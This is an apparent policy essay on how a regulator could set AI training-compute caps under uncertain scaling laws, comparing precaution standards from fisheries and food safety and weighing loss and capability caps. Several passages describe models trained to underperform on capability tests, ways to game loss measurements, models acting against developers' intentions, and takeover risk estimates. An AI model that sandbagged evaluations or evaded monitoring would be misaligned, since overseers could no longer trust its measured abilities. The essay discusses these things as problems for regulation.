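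Between its two-yearly decisions, the council can lower a limit to protect a depleted stock, but it can't raise one because a new assessment is more favourable, unless the old figure came from a data or calculation error. In 2015 one boat caught so many canary rockfish that it could not fish in its part of the fishery until 2017, when limits based on a 2015 assessment took effect. In 2004, and again in 2016 and 2017, the council considered allowing such increases, but it dropped the idea both times.

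### How a compute cap differs

A regulator setting a compute cap would also have to choose how cautious to be when several models fit about equally well. The choice matters more for compute because the models disagree more. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's near-optimal fits, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Suppose a regulator treats those ranges as 90% intervals of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and wants to keep training runs below the compute needed to reach that loss. EFSA's 5% standard would set the limit at the middle estimate divided by 3.7 to 12, a gap of about three to five years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. The fisheries standard of 45% would set it only 10% to 17% below the middle estimate, a gap of three to five months of growth.

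Both fields also try to keep their curves close to the data. EFSA asks experts to choose a benchmark response within the observed range "to avoid extrapolation". It treats a tenfold distance between the benchmark dose and the lowest dose tested as a warning sign. A cap that rises by 0.2 OOM a year would reach ten times today's largest run in five years. The widest of the near-optimal ranges, at 146-fold, would also fail EFSA's test that the upper bound be no more than 50 times the lower one. Model averaging helps less with this kind of extrapolation because it weights each law by how well it fits past runs, so two laws that fit equally well get the same weight however far apart their forecasts are.

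Toxicologists and fishery scientists also have a clearer idea of what they want to avoid. EFSA tells experts not to base a limit on an effect unless they can justify how large it must be to matter. Nobody has done this for pretraining loss, and even Pachocki doesn't know which abilities a further fall in loss will bring.

An AI regulator would also usually have much less data to work with than a chemical regulator. Companies seeking approval for a chemical often supply the studies themselves, but international guidelines set out how to run the tests, and regulators can refit the results. Refitting let EFSA and JECFA trace their disagreement to the choice of models. OpenAI, for example, has published loss figures without the compute used to reach them, so a regulator could not refit its curves in the same way. Fishery managers can fall back on a fixed rule when the uncertainty is too hard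 to estimate. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) describes one from the Mid-Atlantic, which bases the catch on 75% of the estimated best long-run fishing rate. Such a rule still needs an estimate of the sustainable level, and compute caps have no equivalent of that estimate.

The fisheries standard looks lax, but managers can often repair a mistake. US law requires them to rebuild depleted stocks, and most of the west coast stocks that were overfished in 2011 had recovered by 2017. Nationally, however, *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* reports mixed results and suggests two reasons, uncertain science and managers who can't or won't restrict fishing early enough. Some harm from chemicals is reversible too. In the 3-MCPD studies, rats' sperm recovered within weeks after dosing stopped.

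A regulator who finds that a permitted training run went too far can bar the company from using the model, but can't recall copies if someone has published or stolen its weights. Other developers may also learn from what the model can do. A 45% chance of overshooting is therefore much harder to defend for a compute cap than for a year's catch of sablefish. A standard closer to EFSA's 5% would be safer, but it depends on the most extreme forecasts from plausible scaling laws, and existing training runs test those forecasts least.

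## How a regulator could set the cap under uncertainty

A regulator who wants to limit the growth of training compute has to choose a specific limit, even though the fitted curves give different forecasts. One option is to use the best estimate of the effect of each increase in compute. More cautious options are to plan for the unfavourable end of one fit's interval, or for the unfavourable edge of the whole prediction envelope. The regulator could also permit only small increases, measuring the resulting models and refitting the scaling law before each new one. Another option is to cap measured loss or capability instead of compute.

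### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a rise of 5 points a year in the frontier's score on a capability index. The best estimate is that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. One fitted law gives an interval of 8 to 12.5 points, but the near-optimal fits together allow anything from 5 to 25. The permitted step, in OOM, is

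step = tolerance / gain per OOM

| Gain per OOM the regulator plans for | Permitted yearly step | Yearly rise if the true gain is 5 | If it is 10 | If it is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best estimate) | 3.2× (0.5 OOM) | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 (cautious end of one fit's interval) | 2.5× (0.4 OOM) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 25 (cautious edge of the envelope) | 1.58× (0.2 OOM) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With these numbers, the most cautious step happens to equal Nardo's 0.2 OOM target. It never exceeds the tolerance, but if the best estimate is right, it gives up 3 of the 5 points that the regulator was willing to allow. A step based on the best estimate would be 2.5 times as large. If the true gain is 25 points per OOM, the index would then rise by 62.5 points in five years instead of 25.

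The best estimate of 10 points per OOM is plausible. At the recent pace of 0.7 OOM a year, it implies 7 points a year from compute. Adding the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found at fixed loss gives about 14, which is the pace Epoch AI reports for the frontier. The tolerance is harder to justify because the index has no natural unit. A rise from 130 to 135 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 155 to 160.

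### Three ways to use a forecast

Setting the cap at the best estimate requires the least data, just one fitted scaling law and one relation between loss and the index. Such a cap exceeds the tolerance about half the time even if the regulator's beliefs are well calibrated. Nobody prominent in the current debate defends this method, but existing laws rest on similar reasoning. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assume that more pretraining is the path to more capable AI. Caputo thought in January 2025 that gains from pretraining might be stalling, which looks wrong now that OpenAI's loss has fallen faster in 2026. Caputo also noted that companies were turning to reasoning, and that shift did make the older forecasts fail.

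To use the cautious end of one fit's interval, a regulator needs data from the individual training runs to see how much they scatter around the curve. The cautious end allows for noise in the runs but not for a wrong formula, which is usually the larger error. Food safety regulators use the low end of an interval, but only after averaging over several fitted models.

To build the envelope, the regulator has to search through all the near-optimal fits, preferably for several formulas. The regulator also has to decide how much worse than the best fit a law can be and still count, and this choice affects the answer. Even then, the true loss can fall outside the envelope. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's artificial example, it was far below the lowest forecast, so even the most cautious regulator would have expected too little progress.

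Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, come closest to this kind of caution. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China should prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting it too high would do massive harm.

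That limit does not grow, and it is very strict. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B exceed it four- to fivefold, and Grok 4 exceeds it 500-fold. At 0.2 OOM a year, compute would take more than 13 years to grow 500-fold. Scher and colleagues did not derive 10^24 from a fitted curve, and they expect negotiators to adjust it. Because better algorithms and data make models of a given size more capable over time, their agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

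### How cautious to be

The right amount of caution depends on how bad it is to permit too much compared with permitting too little. Let x be the step the regulator permits, in OOM, and X the largest step that would have stayed within the tolerance. The regulator doesn't know X. Each OOM of excess causes a loss of c_o (overshoot), and each OOM needlessly forbidden causes a loss of c_u (undershoot).

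Raising x slightly adds a cost in proportion to c_o if X is below x, and saves a cost in proportion to c_u if X is above it. The expected cost is lowest when the two balance:

c_o · P(X < x) = c_u · P(X > x)

This gives

P(X < x) = c_u / (c_o + c_u)

The left side is the chance of overshoot that the regulator should accept. A large gain per OOM means a small X, so the regulator should plan for a gain at the quantile

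q = c_o / (c_o + c_u)

The quantile q is the loss from overshoot divided by the sum of the losses from overshoot and undershoot. If overshoot causes four times as much loss as undershoot, q is 0.8, and the regulator should plan for a gain that has an 80% chance of exceeding the true one. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

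To apply it to the invented example, suppose the gain has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 25. (The 5th percentile is then 4, close to the lower end of the range.)

| Cost of overshoot divided by cost of undershoot | Quantile | Gain per OOM to plan for | Permitted yearly step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 3.2× |
| 3 | 75% | 14.6 | 2.2× |
| 9 | 90% | 20.4 | 1.76× |
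| 19 | 95% | 25 | 1.58× |
| 99 | 99% | 36.5 | 1.37× |

The best estimate is the right cap only if setting the cap too high is as bad as setting it too low. West coast fishery managers who accept a 45% chance of overfishing act as if a limit that is too high is only 1.2 times as bad as one that is too low, while the 5% standard in food safety implies a ratio of 19.

The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the excess compute. If it rises in proportion to the excess index points instead, high values of the gain get more weight, because each excess OOM does more harm at those values. In the same example, a ratio of 1 would permit 2.3× instead of 3.2×, and a ratio of 19 would permit 1.40× instead of 1.58×. If harm jumps at some unknown threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, neither assumption is quite right, and the regulator would have to estimate where the threshold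 lies.

Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about this ratio. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, hurt industry and give up the American lead, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A ratio that high shrinks the permitted step towards 1×, which is a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers going too slowly much more harmful than they do. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits of AI are large. He still wants speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

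AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* shows how the harm from undershooting can lead a regulator to tolerate more risk. In one illustration, running at full speed from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. Spread over the period and three companies, the 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month. AI Futures Project calls this threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

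### Gains that use no extra compute

The example has so far assumed that all progress comes from compute. If better algorithms, data and post-training add n points a year by themselves, less of the tolerance is left for compute:

step = (tolerance − n) / gain per OOM

With the same invented tolerance of 5 points, the permitted steps are:

| Yearly gain without extra compute | Step if each OOM adds 5 points | If it adds 10 | If it adds 25 |
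|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10× | 3.2× | 1.58× |
| 2 points | 4.0× | 2.0× | 1.32× |
| 4.8 points | 1.10× | 1.05× | 1.02× |
| 6.9 points | 0.42× | 0.65× | 0.84× |

The last two rows use the low end of Ivanov's interval and Ivanov's best estimate, 6.9. At the low end, the largest run could hardly grow at all. At the best estimate, gains unrelated to compute exceed the whole tolerance, and the largest run would have to shrink by 35% a year to offset them. The cautious assumption about the gain per OOM then switches from the highest value to the lowest, because shrinking runs helps less when compute matters less. A regulator planning for the lowest value would have to cut runs by 58% a year.

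Gains outside a cap could be smaller than Ivanov's figure, because Ivanov studied only open-weight models and a broad cap would count reinforcement learning as compute. But they would have to be much smaller for a tolerance of 5 points to allow anything like the recent growth in compute. Ivanov's figure also leaves out gains from better pretraining data and recipes, which would continue under a cap.

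Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that training compute predicts frontier capability less well than outsiders had thought. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little. Since June, Anthropic has asked regulators to lower the oversight threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

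*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since dangerous models may soon need less compute than monitors can track. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers most models, not all, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more compute.

Either way, the disclosure shows that a cap on the largest run in the world would let developers with smaller runs grow much faster than the cap itself. If the limit started at Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP and rose by 0.2 OOM, it would reach 7.9×10^26 after a year. A developer now at 10^26 could then grow its runs almost eightfold and still comply. In the invented example, that is a gain of 9 points at the best estimate and 22 at the cautious edge. A cap on each company's largest run would prevent this, but it would preserve the current ranking of companies,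 and Nardo's commenters objected to that kind of unequal treatment.

The capability gained from a given amount of compute also depends on how developers use it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives reasoning training as the main example of a technique whose returns to compute differ from those of pretraining. A regulator who based the cap on a pretraining curve would misjudge the effect of any compute developers move into reasoning training.

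### Small steps and repeated measurement

A regulator who measures the frontier each year doesn't need to know why it moved. In the invented example, the regulator might permit 1.58× growth in the first year and find that the index rose 8 points from all causes combined. If the tolerance is a total rise of 10 points over two years, 2 points are left for the second year. The regulator then refits the curve and sets the second year's cap, which could allow no growth.

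This requires a trusted capability test and access to models that companies have not released. It also takes time, because the tests are noisy. Epoch AI's index has a 90% interval about 6 points wide for each model, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 4 points either way. A 0.2 OOM step raises the index by 2 points if the gain is 10 points per OOM and by 5 if it is 25, so the regulator can't reliably tell these apart from one year's result. Even with no other source of progress, the regulator would need about 0.57 OOM of growth, or nearly three years at this pace, to have a 95% chance of picking the right one. Larger steps would reveal the gain sooner but would do more damage if it turned out to be 25 points per OOM.

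The AI Futures Project favours a version of this rule that limits how companies divide their compute instead of the size of a training run. Under one of the options in *How to pace the US frontier*, each company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and code from their safety research, which would remove most of the incentive to pass off ordinary research as safety work. Government testers would measure capability with something like the Epoch index, plus private benchmarks that companies could not train for, and would adjust the percentages.

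Better algorithms can undercut a growth cap. Limiting the whole research budget addresses this weakness, since companies need compute for the experiments that produce those algorithms. Companies could still cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data on their models and counting the compute as serving customers, so the proposal would ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' logs. They might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and searching the company's records for signs that it trained them to fail.

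Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify how companies use their compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's illustrative disclosure, an unrestricted company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough by itself.

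In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that stronger audits could keep the accounting error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade them. If that means 6% of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% of its compute for capability research, or 1.4 times the limit. That overshoot is small compared with the fivefold range of gains in the example.

The AI Futures Project also criticises its own rule because a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time early, while AI systems are still fairly weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when the risk is higher and AI systems could help with safety research. The team would prefer independent assessors to estimate each company's risk directly, but this takes more preparation, depends on the assessors' judgement and would give a hostile government a way to punish a company it dislikes.

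The regulator may also struggle to get the data for refitting. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with the same access could use such evidence privately, but outside researchers couldn't check the resulting cap. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not settle the next step.

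### Capping loss or capability

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements instead of compute. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. A loss limit does not require converting compute to loss, so uncertainty about the loss exponent no longer matters, and it automatically counts gains from better algorithms and data. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency have driven much of the recent acceleration.

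To apply a common limit, a regulator would need every company's loss on the same text, in units that do not depend on the tokenizer. Among the proposal's weaknesses, Pachocki lists that companies are hard to compare, that the lowest possible loss is unknown, that loss is not linked to specific dangerous abilities, and that models improve after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. They also don't think the unknown lowest loss or the missing link to dangerous abilities matters much now, because they think there is already enough reason to slow down.

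Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections, the main one being that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and about 0.90 for o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most.

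Kaplan also thinks developers could game the limit. The Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) describes his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, though it could still be extremely capable.

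A less obvious way to game the measurement would take little effort. A company could train its model to give a meaningless token a 10% probability at every step. The probability of each real token would fall by a tenth, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That is almost five years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, and the company could undo it by ignoring the meaningless token. Auditors who read the training code would probably notice something this crude. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear whether a change counts as gaming, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

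Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training models, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is serious, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in which measure regulators choose. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing base models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would come too late to stop the development that worries them most.

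They still support the proposal, though they think others would work better. Their other main worry is an overhang of algorithms that companies discover but are not allowed to use, which would let a company jump ahead if the limit ended or someone stole the ideas. In their view, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained from the delay. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

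Kaplan supports publishing loss but would combine it with the capability of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete one. A capability cap covers gains from every source, but it fails if the tests are weak or a company can hide what its models can do. It also requires auditors to see internal models, so Kaplan proposes that companies admit independent auditors.

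### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would use compute only to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and would rely on capability tests and risk assessments to decide what a developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because a company can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can confirm it without revealing trade secrets, and using less of it usually makes a model weaker.

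Regulators can set a threshold of this kind without an accurate scaling law, because a mistake would do little harm. If the threshold is too low, they examine some harmless models, and if it is too high, they miss some risky ones. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, as long as regulators could remove them when tests showed they were unnecessary. They also say that regulators might need to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or raise it if evidence shows that models above it pose little risk.

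Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much. This was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that companies rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. They themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, that equals 3.5 to 6.5 years of growth that a regulator counting only pretraining compute would miss.

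### Are cautious caps arbitrary?

A critic could object that the envelope's edge depends on choices that have little to do with AI. In the invented example, adding one more formula that forecasts 50 points per OOM would cut the permitted step from 1.58× to 1.26×. Widening the tolerance for near-optimal fits could also shrink the step. A regulator who always plans for the worst surviving fit would let whoever proposes the most alarming formula set the cap.

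The quantile rule gives each forecast a weight, so an implausible formula moves the cap only slightly. If the regulator gives the 50-point formula a 1% probability, the 95th percentile hardly changes. But the regulator still has to choose the weights, and past runs can't show how to divide weight between laws that fit them equally well. That takes judgement. The regulator can at least choose the weights before seeing the resulting cap and publish them with its reasons.

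A strict cap also gives developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty. If new runs showed that the gain could not exceed 15 points per OOM, the cautious step in the example would rise from 1.58× to 2.2×. Companies hold most of the data that could show this, and they currently gain nothing by sharing it. This argument is weaker for uncertainty that no existing data can reduce, such as the chance of another jump like the one from reasoning models. It also assumes that a strict cap does little harm in the meantime, which Amodei would dispute, and a cap that applied in only one country would do more harm.

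### Measuring only after the model exists

Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter because regulators can run them only after a company has trained the model. Taking small steps and measuring between them has the same problem, as does a capability cap. If a run overshoots, someone could already steal or misuse the model by the time the regulator finds out.

Small steps limit the damage but don't prevent it. In the invented example, the extra compute from a 1.58× step raises the index by 5 points in the worst case, compared with 12.5 points for a 3.2× step. But the index is an average, so a specific ability on the steep part of an S-shaped curve could improve much more than the index does.

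Testing during training would give earlier warning. Loss falls throughout a run, so a developer could stop before reaching a loss limit, and auditors could test partly trained copies of the model at agreed points. The auditors would have to allow for the learning-rate schedule, which often lowers the loss quickly near the end, and they could not measure what reinforcement learning would add later.

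Another option is to restrict how companies use a finished model. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Amodei proposes a similar delay, which Kaplan thinks could be combined with the new measurements. Either delay would give testers time to examine a model before it could help build its successor. According to Faisal, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement.

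This kind of delay doesn't protect against theft, and auditors would have to tell AI research apart from other uses of the same model. But the delay depends much less on the forecast than a cap does, because the waiting period applies whether or not the scaling law was right.
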